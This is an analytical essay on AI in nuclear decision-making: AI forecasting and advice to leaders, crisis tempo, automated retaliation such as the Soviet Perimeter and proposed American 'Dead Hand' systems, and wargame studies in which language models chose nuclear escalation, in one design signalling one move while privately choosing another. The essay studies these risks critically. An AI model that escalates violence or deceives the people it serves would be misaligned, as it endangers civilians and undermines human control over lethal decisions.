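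In an example Peters invented, the United States considers destroying a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in response, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. The total chance of nuclear use is 12%. Planners who had thought of the raid as a conventional operation might well drop it on seeing that figure, and this is the strongest point in favour of the proposal. Staffs already guess at a rival's reactions, often without writing down any probability.

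But nobody could check the figures. If the true chance of a strike on Hawaii were 4% rather than 2%, a hundred comparable wars would produce four such strikes on average instead of two, and luck could easily hide the difference. There have been no comparable wars. Researchers could score a model's forecasts of lesser events, such as military exercises or sanctions, but a model that did well on those might still be wrong about what a leader facing defeat would do.

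Another difficulty is that the model's precise percentages will reflect any mistake planners make about what China wants. Peters also mentions a King's College London study in which AI models usually resorted to nuclear weapons in wargames, and takes it as a reason to deny them authority over launches. That tendency, if real, could also distort their predictions.

Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI models if they can predict an adversary's response better than people can. That is reasonable, but it would be very hard to show that they can. Lin also supports using AI in nuclear planning, but regards judgements of intent, one of its most ambitious uses, as inherently risky because they lack a clear right answer. A more modest use would be to have a model list possible reactions that planners had overlooked, without giving probabilities. A person could then judge each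 suggestion on its merits, and a bad one would waste only a few minutes.

### Direct advice to a leader

The argument for giving a president an AI adviser starts from how poor the present arrangement is. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* concedes that a president might decide better with many experienced advisers and hours or days to think, but a president warned of an attack would probably have neither. Well-designed software might at least help the president compare the military effects and civilian deaths from options tailored to the situation.

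This argument is persuasive for questions that a calculation can answer. Software could quickly show how many people live near each target, and experts could test the method years in advance. The argument is much weaker for whether the attack is real and what the other side intends, which are the questions that matter first.

Bad advice is also harder to catch at this point than at earlier stages, because few people remain between the output and the order. A language model's answer may depend on how the president words the question, and the reasons it gives when an adviser asks for them may not reflect how it reached that answer. Depp and Scharre ask whether a person may simply deliver an algorithm's recommendation to attack, or must first understand the data and form a judgement. The president gets a second opinion only under the stricter rule, which requires an adviser who has seen the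 evidence before the conference starts.

### More minutes or a faster crisis

How much time AI could save a leader depends on what sets the pace, which in a missile attack is the missiles' flight time. Software that cut two minutes from the assessment could give the president two more minutes to decide. But it could not make radars detect long-range missiles any sooner than about ten minutes after launch, which limits the time it could save.

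In a slower crisis, the two governments set the pace themselves, and quicker staff work can bring quicker moves. Take some invented figures. Two states exchange a military or diplomatic move every six hours for three days, which makes 12 moves, and each move has a 1% chance of causing a disastrous misreading. If the chances are independent, the total risk is:

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

Now suppose AI cuts the interval to one hour and also halves the chance of misreading each move. There are 72 moves, and the total risk is:

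1 − 0.995⁷² ≈ 30%

Better analysis has made each move safer, but the faster pace it allows has made the crisis as a whole more dangerous. Leaders could avoid this by moving no faster than before and using the time saved to think, but each would have to trust the other to do the same.

Strategic Command's statements suggest that it wants speed as well as time to think. Shanahan quotes Cotton telling senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". In the August 2026 speech, Correll warned that adversaries could use AI in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks" (Breaking Defense, *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says*, 2026), a warning that a Chinese planner could fairly make about American software.

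Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also warn that current systems could speed up escalation spirals and overwhelm leaders with information. The risk of overload undercuts a common assumption in the case for AI support, that more information makes a leader better informed.

Much depends on whether a state can safely wait before acting. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare as a risk, but argues that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. A president who is sure that the country's submarines will survive an attack can ignore a rival's faster pace, but even very good software won't let a president do so while fearing the loss of the country's missiles within the hour.

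### Scharre and Depp after two years

In January 2024, Depp and Scharre wanted Russia and China to join the American, British and French promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. An agreement between the United States and China was then only a rumour. They also wanted the Pentagon to say which actions count as "critical to informing" a president's decision, and how much of the underlying data people must review.

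Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited the argument that June in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. The clearest change was in diplomacy. In November 2024, China had publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp called this a valuable first step and still held that such a commitment leaves much work to do.

Scharre and Depp also reported that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continued on uses such as protecting NC3 from cyberattack. They said the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This can be consistent with Correll's testimony that AI is integral to Strategic Command's mission, because a command can depend on AI for analysis while the wider department puts its effort elsewhere.

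## The case that AI will not control nuclear weapons and the danger lies with people

Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, thinks the debate about AI in nuclear decisions is focused on the wrong danger. Writing for AI Frontiers in June 2026, he predicted that AI would not start a nuclear war "anytime soon" and that no government was likely to delegate a launch to a machine, now or later. He thinks the danger is that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war.

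Singer's complaint is partly about the money and attention given to research on AI's readiness for nuclear war. He counts scores of such projects, including a King's College London study whose models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Their funders include the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, Anthropic and several large foundations. He doesn't show that any of this money would otherwise have gone to other nuclear research.

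Some officials were impatient with the subject too. Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that when AI came up during the Biden administration, people who worked on nuclear weapons tended to answer, "We have a lot of other problems." New weapons were late and over budget, China and Russia were putting pressure on America's allies, and nobody had settled how many more warheads the country needed. Vaddi recalls that most of them couldn't see what AI would change, so their impatience may have come partly from unfamiliarity with it.

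### Why no government would hand over the decision

Singer gives four reasons, starting with the technology. A system that controlled nuclear weapons would have to withstand an enemy deliberately feeding it false data, which engineers have found very hard to achieve. It would also have no real examples to learn from, because no two states have ever fought each other with nuclear weapons. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that armed forces want their weapons to work. The fear that nobody can fully test AI in critical systems is already a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military.

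These are good reasons to distrust such a system, but they don't show that every government will. States have planned nuclear wars in detail even though nobody has experience of commanding one. Engineers could train the software on simulated attacks, and a government might persuade itself that the simulations were realistic enough. Horowitz warns that people often overrate a new technology in its early years. He thinks the risk is greatest when people are so enthusiastic about an algorithm that they deploy it before researchers have solved its safety problems.

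The legal obstacles look weaker. Singer cites a section of the American defence authorisation act for 2025 that calls for a human in the loop, and the November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, but he concedes that governments can change or ignore laws. Vaddi says of the statement, "I wouldn't call it an agreement", because the two governments only put the same sentence into their separate accounts of a meeting. Kimball adds that no mechanism exists for holding a state to the human-in-the-loop principle.

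Singer's main argument is political. A president who would never let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice will not let one choose nuclear war, he argues, and an elected leader who proposed it would soon be out of office. He cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, according to Singer, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch.

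This argument is persuasive about the choice to go to war, but less so about what happens afterwards. A dictator who distrusts the army may worry that officers will refuse the order to launch. Horowitz suggests that such a leader might welcome algorithms because they reduce the number of people between the leader and the launch. The same wish to keep control would then be a reason to automate how an order is carried out. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* suggests that automation might also make a nuclear threat more believable.

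Singer's last reason is that the armed forces have little need for AI in nuclear war. They want it for conventional fighting, where they have to find, strike and check thousands of moving targets. American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance.

Some nuclear targets are hard to find, though. The United States threatens adversaries' nuclear forces as part of its strategy, and Vaddi gives the example of a mobile missile launcher hidden in a forest. If the intelligence on its position is slightly out of date, the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it. Software that tracked the launcher better would reduce the number of warheads needed or make a conventional weapon sufficient. Chris McGuire, a former White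 House official who spoke alongside Vaddi, expects that once a nuclear war had begun, AI would make many decisions, potentially including some about further nuclear use. He would reserve only the decision on first use for a person. Singer's point therefore holds best for a deliberate first strike on fixed targets.

### The Chinese procurement study

Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to show that China shares these priorities. Projects using AI for nuclear decisions, he writes, "did not feature once". The study is *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They gathered requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to attract bids from companies. They used keywords and a language model to pick out the AI-related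 ones, translated them with the model, and then read a large subset themselves, looking for uses in command, communications, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

Their analysis does not discuss nuclear decisions, so the claim that there were no such projects is Singer's own reading. Even if such projects existed, one would not expect to find them in the collection, which contains no classified documents. The researchers also found no request for a major weapons system in it. Many of the contracts were small experiments with deadlines of three to six months. The PLA published them partly to reach companies that had never worked with it, and an army is unlikely to look for nuclear command software that way.

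A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose someone believed beforehand that there was a 30% chance of a secret Chinese project on AI for nuclear decisions, and that such a project had a 5% chance of showing up in public requests. After finding nothing, that person should revise the 30% to:

(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 29%

The absence of a nuclear project from the PLA's requests would be stronger evidence that none exists if the PLA were careless with secrets, and there is some sign that it is. Probasco and colleagues were surprised by how openly it asked for help with tracking satellites, cyber operations and making fake videos. But even if a nuclear project had a 50% chance of appearing in the requests, the estimated chance that one exists would fall only to about 18%.

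The researchers did find requests that pose a problem for Singer's argument. The PLA asked for systems that would collect news, social media and business data, predict political tensions and support strategic decisions. In one request, it asked for help planning responses to "major international and domestic events". The researchers think these tools may appeal to the PLA because it doubts the judgement of its own officers. They don't describe any request that mentions nuclear weapons, but a system that Chinese leaders used to judge whether the United States was preparing for war would matter a great deal in a nuclear crisis.

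Chinese writings on nuclear warning suggest pressure for speed alongside some awareness of its dangers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors worried mainly about false negatives, such as failing to notice a real attack. More recently, a military university praised a Rocket Force research director for removing security measures that slowed command and control. But another expert, writing in the PLA's newspaper in 2021, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning. These sources do not show what software China uses.

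### Arms racing and misperception

The first danger Singer accepts is an arms race in AI. In older races, a state could be well behind and still feel fairly safe. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, or 59% as many, and its fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, or 16% as many. Singer thinks no leader would tolerate such a ratio in AI, because leaders believe that whoever gets ahead may stay ahead for good. Nobody is sure which uses of AI matter most, so it is also harder to know when a country has enough.

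Edward Geist, a nuclear specialist at the research organisation RAND, said in a World Economic Forum (2018) article that people who think they will lose if they hesitate could get "itchier trigger fingers". AI would then make war more likely, he said, even though humans would still nominally be in control.

Singer's evidence for this is mostly statements by leaders, such as Vladimir Putin's 2017 claim that the leader in AI would rule the world. States that have changed their nuclear posture because they were losing at AI are harder to find. China trails the United States in the most advanced models, according to Probasco and colleagues, and it has competed by putting the AI it has to wide military use rather than panicking.

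The arms race Singer fears could also undermine his prediction that governments will keep AI out of nuclear decisions. SIPRI warns that a state afraid of falling behind might put more automation and AI into its nuclear forces, or adopt launch on warning. Mallory Stewart, the former arms control official, told Angry Planet that arms racing and the retreat from regulation would worsen all the other problems with AI.

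Singer's second danger is misperception. Forged images may mislead leaders, and AI systems make errors, but he worries more about overconfident people. Before the First World War, many wrongly thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured whoever attacked first, and this belief helped drive the rush to war. He hears the same assumption about AI today.

AI is also harder to measure than older weapons. Analysts can count warships and warheads, but they learn little about how well a rival's software would perform in battle by counting its data centres. Americans misjudged even countable weapons in the 1950s, when they believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Two rival military AI systems might first interact in a real crisis, without either side knowing beforehand how that would go.

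The Chinese requests are better evidence for this danger than for the claim Singer draws from them. Probasco and colleagues suggest that if Chinese leaders came to rely on AI to interpret world events, the United States might have to rethink how it sends signals. If Washington moved a warship as a warning, software analyzing news reports might classify the move as something else.

### Hypersonic missiles first

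The third danger is weapons that leave leaders less time to decide. Singer means boost-glide missiles, a type of hypersonic weapon, such as Russia's Avangard, China's DF-27 and America's Dark Eagle. A rocket carries up a glider and releases it, and the glider then steers through the atmosphere towards its target. It is not much faster than an ordinary long-range missile, but it can go round sensors and defences, so Singer expects defenders to detect it much later.

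Simple geometry explains part of this. A ground radar can't see below the horizon, and it can see an object at height *h* only from a distance of about:

√(2*Rh* + *h*²), where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km

Because of the Earth's curvature, a ground-based radar can detect a glider at a height of 50 km from no more than about 800 km away, and a ballistic warhead at 1,000 km from about 3,700 km away. If both travel towards the radar at 6 km a second, it gives roughly two minutes' warning of the glider and ten of the warhead. These heights and the speed are illustrative.

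Singer writes that such weapons cut a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. That overstates the change, since an American president already has less than ten minutes to decide after an ordinary missile launch. Infrared satellites would still detect the rocket that carries the glider. The main loss, still a serious one, would be the radar's confirmation and its estimate of where the weapon was heading, which would leave the president relying more heavily on one kind of sensor.

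It is less clear that AI is to blame, and hypersonic missiles are better understood as a nuclear risk in their own right. Singer says they use AI-enabled control and navigation, but a glider with ordinary guidance software would stay below the radar horizon just as well. Horowitz treats hypersonic weapons as a separate technology that, like AI, speeds up war. He thinks AI adds the chance that hurried people will trust an algorithm too much.

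This supports Singer's advice that arms control should focus first on physical weapons that already shorten decision time. Inspectors can at least look for a missile, whereas Lin doubts that they could verify limits on software. But Singer does not specify whether he wants a ban, a cap or limits on testing. America, Russia and China would also all have to limit weapons they have worked hard to build.

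He dismisses measures to keep AI from nuclear weapons as "purely symbolic". He argues that Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would ever have considered letting a machine make the decision. McGuire describes a similar attitude at the Pentagon. When he suggested in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions, officials replied, in effect, "Why would anyone do that?" The promise got into the 2022 review of nuclear policy partly because officials had more pressing things to argue about.

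Even so, McGuire is glad that the United States made the promise, because China rarely commits itself to anything on nuclear policy and the promise gave diplomats something to ask Beijing to match. He would also rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, since they might add so little military value that states would lose almost nothing by giving them up. But Horowitz expects states that fear losing their nuclear forces in a first strike to be the least willing to sign a ban, because they might want an automatic trigger. A ban could therefore end up binding mainly states that did not want such weapons anyway.

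### Influence without authority

Singer's four reasons mainly concern who has the authority to launch. They are much weaker as reasons to keep AI out of the information a leader receives beforehand. An office can use a language model for summaries even if an enemy could fool the model. A person still authorises the launch, as the law requires. The leader gives up no power by reading a briefing, and staff with forty reports to condense do need the software. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, AI may spread from early warning to decision support as confidence in it grows.

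Singer thinks it very unlikely that leaders would consult an AI about a nuclear strike, and says they would not blindly follow its advice against their own judgement. Leaders are usually self-confident, so this is plausible when they know that the advice comes from a machine. But his argument doesn't cover cases where a model has already shaped the facts behind that judgement.

A sceptic could also reply that this is the misperception Singer warns about. Singer notes that the civilian language models now entering military systems learned largely from the open internet, which he considers a poor basis for accuracy in war. He could fairly cite the hypothetical crisis described earlier, in which people gave every order, as an example of that misperception.

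So the disagreement is largely about remedies. Singer wants to teach political and military leaders what AI can and can't do. That would help, but the teaching would have to be thorough, because Horowitz and his colleague Lauren Kahn found that people with only a little knowledge of AI tend to be overconfident in it. Even well-taught leaders would need the disclosure that Shanahan proposes.

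## Would a state automate a nuclear launch?

Singer and other sceptics expect no government to let a machine order a nuclear launch, mainly because leaders want to keep that power for themselves. Some of the history is hard to reconcile with this view. In the 1980s the Soviet Union automated much of its system for retaliating after a nuclear attack, and in 2019 two American defence specialists argued that the United States might have to go further.

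### Why a leader might want to lose control

A state that can retaliate may not believe a nuclear threat, because carrying it out would be close to suicide for the state that made it. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped much of the theory of deterrence, compared the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

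Governments have several ways to imitate a driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. They can make public threats, keep missiles on high alert or let junior officers decide when to fire, but in each case a person must still choose to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that automation comes closer to throwing away the wheel, because a computer does not take the consequences of a launch into account unless someone programs it to. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal."

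States also have a defensive reason to automate. Leaders may be willing to retaliate but fear that a surprise attack would kill them before they could give the order. An enemy who believes such an attack would work may be tempted to try it. The enemy gains much less by killing the leaders if an automated system would retaliate even if they were dead.

A system built for this defensive purpose can wait until nuclear weapons have exploded on home soil. One built to win a crisis has to fire sooner, perhaps when the enemy uses conventional weapons, so it has many more chances to fire by mistake. Either system works only if the enemy knows it exists. The plot of the film *Dr. Strangelove* depends on this point, because its Soviet leaders have built a doomsday machine but not yet told anyone.

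### Perimeter

The real Soviet system, called Perimeter and nicknamed the Dead Hand, was secret too. When the journalist Nicholas Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*

The most careful account comes from Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. A retaliatory strike would have gone roughly like this:

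1. On a warning of attack, the duty officer at the General Staff called the political and military leaders. If they agreed, they sent a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch.
2. The General Staff waited for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the leaders were still alive, they decided whether to retaliate. They might have let a single explosion pass as an accident.
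4. If the leaders and the General Staff's main command post were gone, a reserve command post could issue the order instead.
5. Perimeter launched special command missiles, which sent the order straight to the missile silos and bypassed every level of command in between.

Schwartz and Horowitz add that the system used sensors for radiation, ground shock and air pressure to detect the explosions, and checked whether its link to the leadership still worked. Perimeter could thus automatically detect an attack, test whether anyone was left in charge and deliver the launch order. People had to switch it on, and an officer in a bunker probably had to approve the launch.

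Accounts of that last step conflict. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites a history of the system that calls it "ultrafast and automated" once the leaders had given the order, and The Moscow Times (2020) referred to reports that it would trigger launches automatically. Podvig thinks it is not known how much freedom the officers in the reserve post had. He also cites Soviet documents from the 1980s about a fully automatic mode, which the leadership would have activated in a "threatening period" after notifying the enemy. The proposal did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way. Those documents deserve more weight than the press reports because they record what officials considered and rejected.

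This history partly supports the sceptics. A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike considered the machine that Singer says nobody would build, and rejected it. But it left only one judgement to a person and automated nearly everything else. That person would have been underground, cut off from Moscow, with little information beyond the readings the machine already had.

The secrecy also suggests that Perimeter was not only a threat. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, told *Wired* that its purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake" (Thompson, 2009). Leaders who saw an ambiguous radar signal could switch the system on and wait. Perimeter would stand down if the signal turned out to be geese. Retaliation would follow a real attack even if the leaders died, so they had no need to fire on a mere warning. This fits Podvig's finding that Soviet planners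 preferred to absorb an attack before responding, partly because their radars gave too little warning to do anything else safely.

Russia still appears to have the system. Lowther and McGiffin quote a former commander of the country's missile forces as saying that it is functioning and has been improved. Podvig told Thompson in 2009 that it had become "just another cog in the machine". In November 2020 Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however advanced it already was. Podvig warns that present procedures may differ from the Soviet ones, so the Soviet refusal to automate the final step does not prove that Russia still refuses to do so.

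### An American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons could leave a president at most six minutes to decide. They proposed that the president decide in advance how the country would respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and order the launch.

They acknowledged that this would go well beyond Perimeter, since the American system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat. It would also lack Perimeter's best safeguard, which is to wait for a nuclear explosion on one's own territory. Such an explosion is much easier to confirm than a distant launch.

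The proposal was more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin listed it as the last of four options. The other three were to make US forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways; to adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent; and to station missiles close to rivals in the hope of forcing them to negotiate. They admitted that AI's failures were "numerous" and that a program cannot practise nuclear war as it can the board game Go. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised their solution as giving AI "control over the launch button", which is a fair summary of the fourth option but not of the whole article. In March 2024 War on the Rocks published another piece by them, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever".

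Within a month, Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, denied their claim that warning time had shrunk in a reply titled *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019). Over a long distance, a hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so leaders would have more time before it landed. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can threaten ports, but not Strategic Command's headquarters, which is inland in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they were also a danger during the Cold War.

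O'Brien's objection about data would hold even if he were wrong about the missiles. An enemy has good reason to feed false information to American sensors before a war, and to attack the sensors and their communications once it starts. A Go program, by contrast, always has complete and accurate information about the board. The automated system would have to determine whether a satellite that stopped transmitting had been attacked or had malfunctioned. If its designers made it cautious enough to ignore such gaps, it would lose the speed that was the reason for building it.

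O'Brien does want AI to help analysts. In 1962, the CIA had photographs of the same Soviet cargo ship at a nuclear storage port and later in Cuba, but its analysts did not connect them until the missile crisis was over. For launch decisions, he prefers cheaper precautions, such as mobile command posts or an Air Force One that can refuel in flight to keep the president aloft longer. Missile submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort", as British ones do, with instructions for the captain if the government has been destroyed.

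The letter is a particularly good answer because it makes retaliation possible after the leaders' deaths without relying on software to recognise an attack. It works only for a state whose submarines can survive an attack, which helps explain why the temptation to automate varies so much between countries. ChinaTalk similarly argued that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but that Russia does. A state with a small arsenal, no submarines at sea and a leader who expects to be the first target would have the best reason to want one.

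### What British voters and politicians made of an automated threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the other use of automation, as a way to win a crisis. They ran three experiments in Britain, all using a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

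Some participants read that Putin would decide whether to launch. Others read that Russian AI would launch automatically if early warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measured how credible the threat was. They also said whether Britain should cross it anyway, which measured how well the threat worked.

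The first two experiments used members of the public. The second experiment dropped a sentence that stated whether Putin or a computer would have the final say, in case that sentence had exaggerated the contrast. The third used Members of Parliament (MPs), whose party balance was close to that of the House of Commons. Because there were few MPs, each one read both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
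|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No clear change, about 39% either way |
| Willingness to cross Putin's line | Down; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Down, but possibly by chance | Down about 9 percentage points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 percentage points | Up | No clear change |

In the first experiment, automation did not clearly make the public feel more threatened by Russia, or more eager to raise military spending or keep Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected all three effects. They suggest that a nuclear threat, even without automation, had already raised these feelings about as high as they would go.

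Automation made the MPs less willing to defend Estonia by force, even though it did not make them think a nuclear strike more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, because nobody can bargain with it, and so more cautious. Or they may have thought voters would accept backing down more easily if the MPs could point to something so unprecedented.

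Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is about ten people, so the result needs repeating. The automated version describes a system that will fire once NATO crosses the line, so if the MPs had taken it literally, the chance of a launch should have been close to 100%, not 39%. They evidently did not, perhaps because they suspected a bluff, a hidden override or a machine that would not work, even though in the scenario intelligence agencies had confirmed the system.

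A real government would find it harder to convince anyone that it had automated nuclear launch. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) concede that a state would hardly show an enemy its source code, and that any state which gained from the threat would be tempted to claim a system it didn't have. They reply that the enemy need only think the system might exist for the threat to work. They expect such claims to be most believable from a leader who is losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust the army.

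They call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest". They advise NATO countries never to build such a system but to rehearse how they would respond to one. They also advise states to strengthen their own second-strike forces and to threaten sanctions against anyone who develops automated launch. The experiments support preparing for the threat, but they are weaker evidence that a leader would make it, because the participants were people on the receiving end, not those who would have to hand over control.

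### How reliable the machine would have to be

Suppose an automatic retaliation system does deter attacks. Whether it makes a country safer then depends on how often it launches by mistake. Take some invented figures. Without the system, the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack is 0.2% a year, and with it the chance falls to 0.1%. Let *m* be the yearly chance that the system itself launches by mistake, and treat an attack and a mistaken launch as equally harmful. The system does net harm if:

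0.1% + *m* > 0.2%, which means *m* > 0.1%

One mistaken launch in a thousand years, on average, would cancel the whole benefit.

If the system also kept leaders from firing on false alarms, as Yarynich argued, and this removed another 0.05% of risk a year, the limit would rise to a 0.15% chance of a mistaken launch a year. Switching the system on only in emergencies might help too. If it ran during one crisis a decade and still gave the same protection, the limit would be a 1% chance of a mistaken launch per crisis. But a crisis is also when sensors are most likely to fail under attack and commanders are most likely to lose contact for ordinary reasons.

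Nobody could confirm from experience that a system met such a limit. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1% a year, engineers would have to watch the system run without a mistaken launch for *n* years, where:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3,000

Forty years without one would rule out only rates above about 7% a year.

Simulation can make up for the missing centuries of operating experience, but only for faults that somebody thought to simulate. An event tree like the one described earlier would have the same problem with linked failures, since a nuclear explosion could disable several parts at once. According to Podvig, Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That is a strict design goal, but it doesn't measure the actual risk. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett treats a false indication in the Dead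 Hand as one of three routes to an inadvertent nuclear war, and finds that the United States appeared to have no consistently used method for assessing that risk.

The benefit of automation is no easier to measure. It would take many lifetimes to detect a fall in the yearly chance of attack from 0.2% to 0.1%. Advocates of automation are therefore asking a government to accept a new way for nuclear war to start in return for protection it could not verify. This is a bad trade for a country that can get similar protection from submarines.

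### What generative AI would add

Perimeter didn't need generative AI because its conditions were simple enough to write as rules: the leaders have activated the system, nuclear weapons have exploded, and nobody in Moscow is answering. The American proposal would need software that is more capable but harder to inspect, because it would have to judge the size and kind of an attack before choosing a response. Even that judgment would mostly involve sorting sensor data, and the president would have written the responses beforehand.

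A language model could in principle take into account things that the rules leave out, such as whether a lone explosion looks like an accident. Soviet leaders kept that choice for themselves. Giving it to a model would weaken the commitment that justified automation in the first place. The driver in Schelling's game wins because he has no steering wheel and cannot swerve, whereas a model that can reconsider could still back down. An enemy might hope to deceive it or argue with it, and since its answers can vary from one run to the next, even its owner could not be sure what it would do.

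Generative AI could still make a bluff more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz think recent progress makes it easy to believe that a state has the technical means to automate a launch. A government could exploit that belief without connecting any model to a missile, and its enemies would have to decide how much to concede while unsure whether the automated system exists.

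## Do language models choose nuclear escalation?

Since 2024, researchers have used wargames and multiple-choice questions to test how readily language models choose nuclear weapons. The results vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, chose to use nuclear weapons in under 0.01% of its answers in one 2026 study and in at least 93% of runs in another, mostly because the two studies gave it different tasks.

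### The first experiments

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in simulated international crises among eight invented countries. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for conciliatory moves to 60 for nuclear escalation. According to the team's policy brief (Stanford HAI, 2024), all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The most escalatory was GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers. This suggests that such training makes models less likely to escalate, though the evidence is weak because only one model lacked it.

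*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other relevant studies from 2024. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US-China crisis game, which had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Aryan Shrivastava's team found that a model's decisions in a military crisis changed when they reworded the prompt or ran the same prompt again.

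In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested how easily a user could make a model escalate less. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small open model that they expected to escalate quickly. Its average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the "temperature", which controls how random the output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the score to 3.33. Telling the model to write some thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the score to 2.76, a fall of 57%.

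Nuclear actions were rare even before these changes, averaging 0.08 per country per simulation, or about six of roughly 2,500 actions. The de-escalation prompt reduced the number to zero.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result shows that a user with no technical training can make a large difference with fewer than 50 extra words. But the same sensitivity would let a careless or hawkish user push a model toward escalation. They also tested only one model, with ten runs per setting, and did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims.

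### Payne's simulated crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, brought the subject to public attention with an experiment described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. One has 1,944 warheads and a small but modern army, while the other has 347 warheads and far more troops. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

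A turn goes like this:

1. Each model assesses the crisis, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It predicts the opponent's next move.
3. It announces a signal, meaning what it says it will do, and privately chooses an action, which may be different.
4. The program reveals both actions at once, so neither side can wait to see what the other does.
5. The side that chose the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and both sides lose forces in the fighting.

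A big enough lead in territory ends the game. Otherwise the side that is ahead when time runs out wins.

The actions come from a 30-step escalation ladder, which Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight steps are conciliatory, from a symbolic concession to complete surrender. Another returns all forces to where they were before the crisis, eleven are diplomatic, economic or conventional, and ten involve nuclear weapons. Payne gave each step a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. A limited nuclear strike is 450, a threat against cities 850 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

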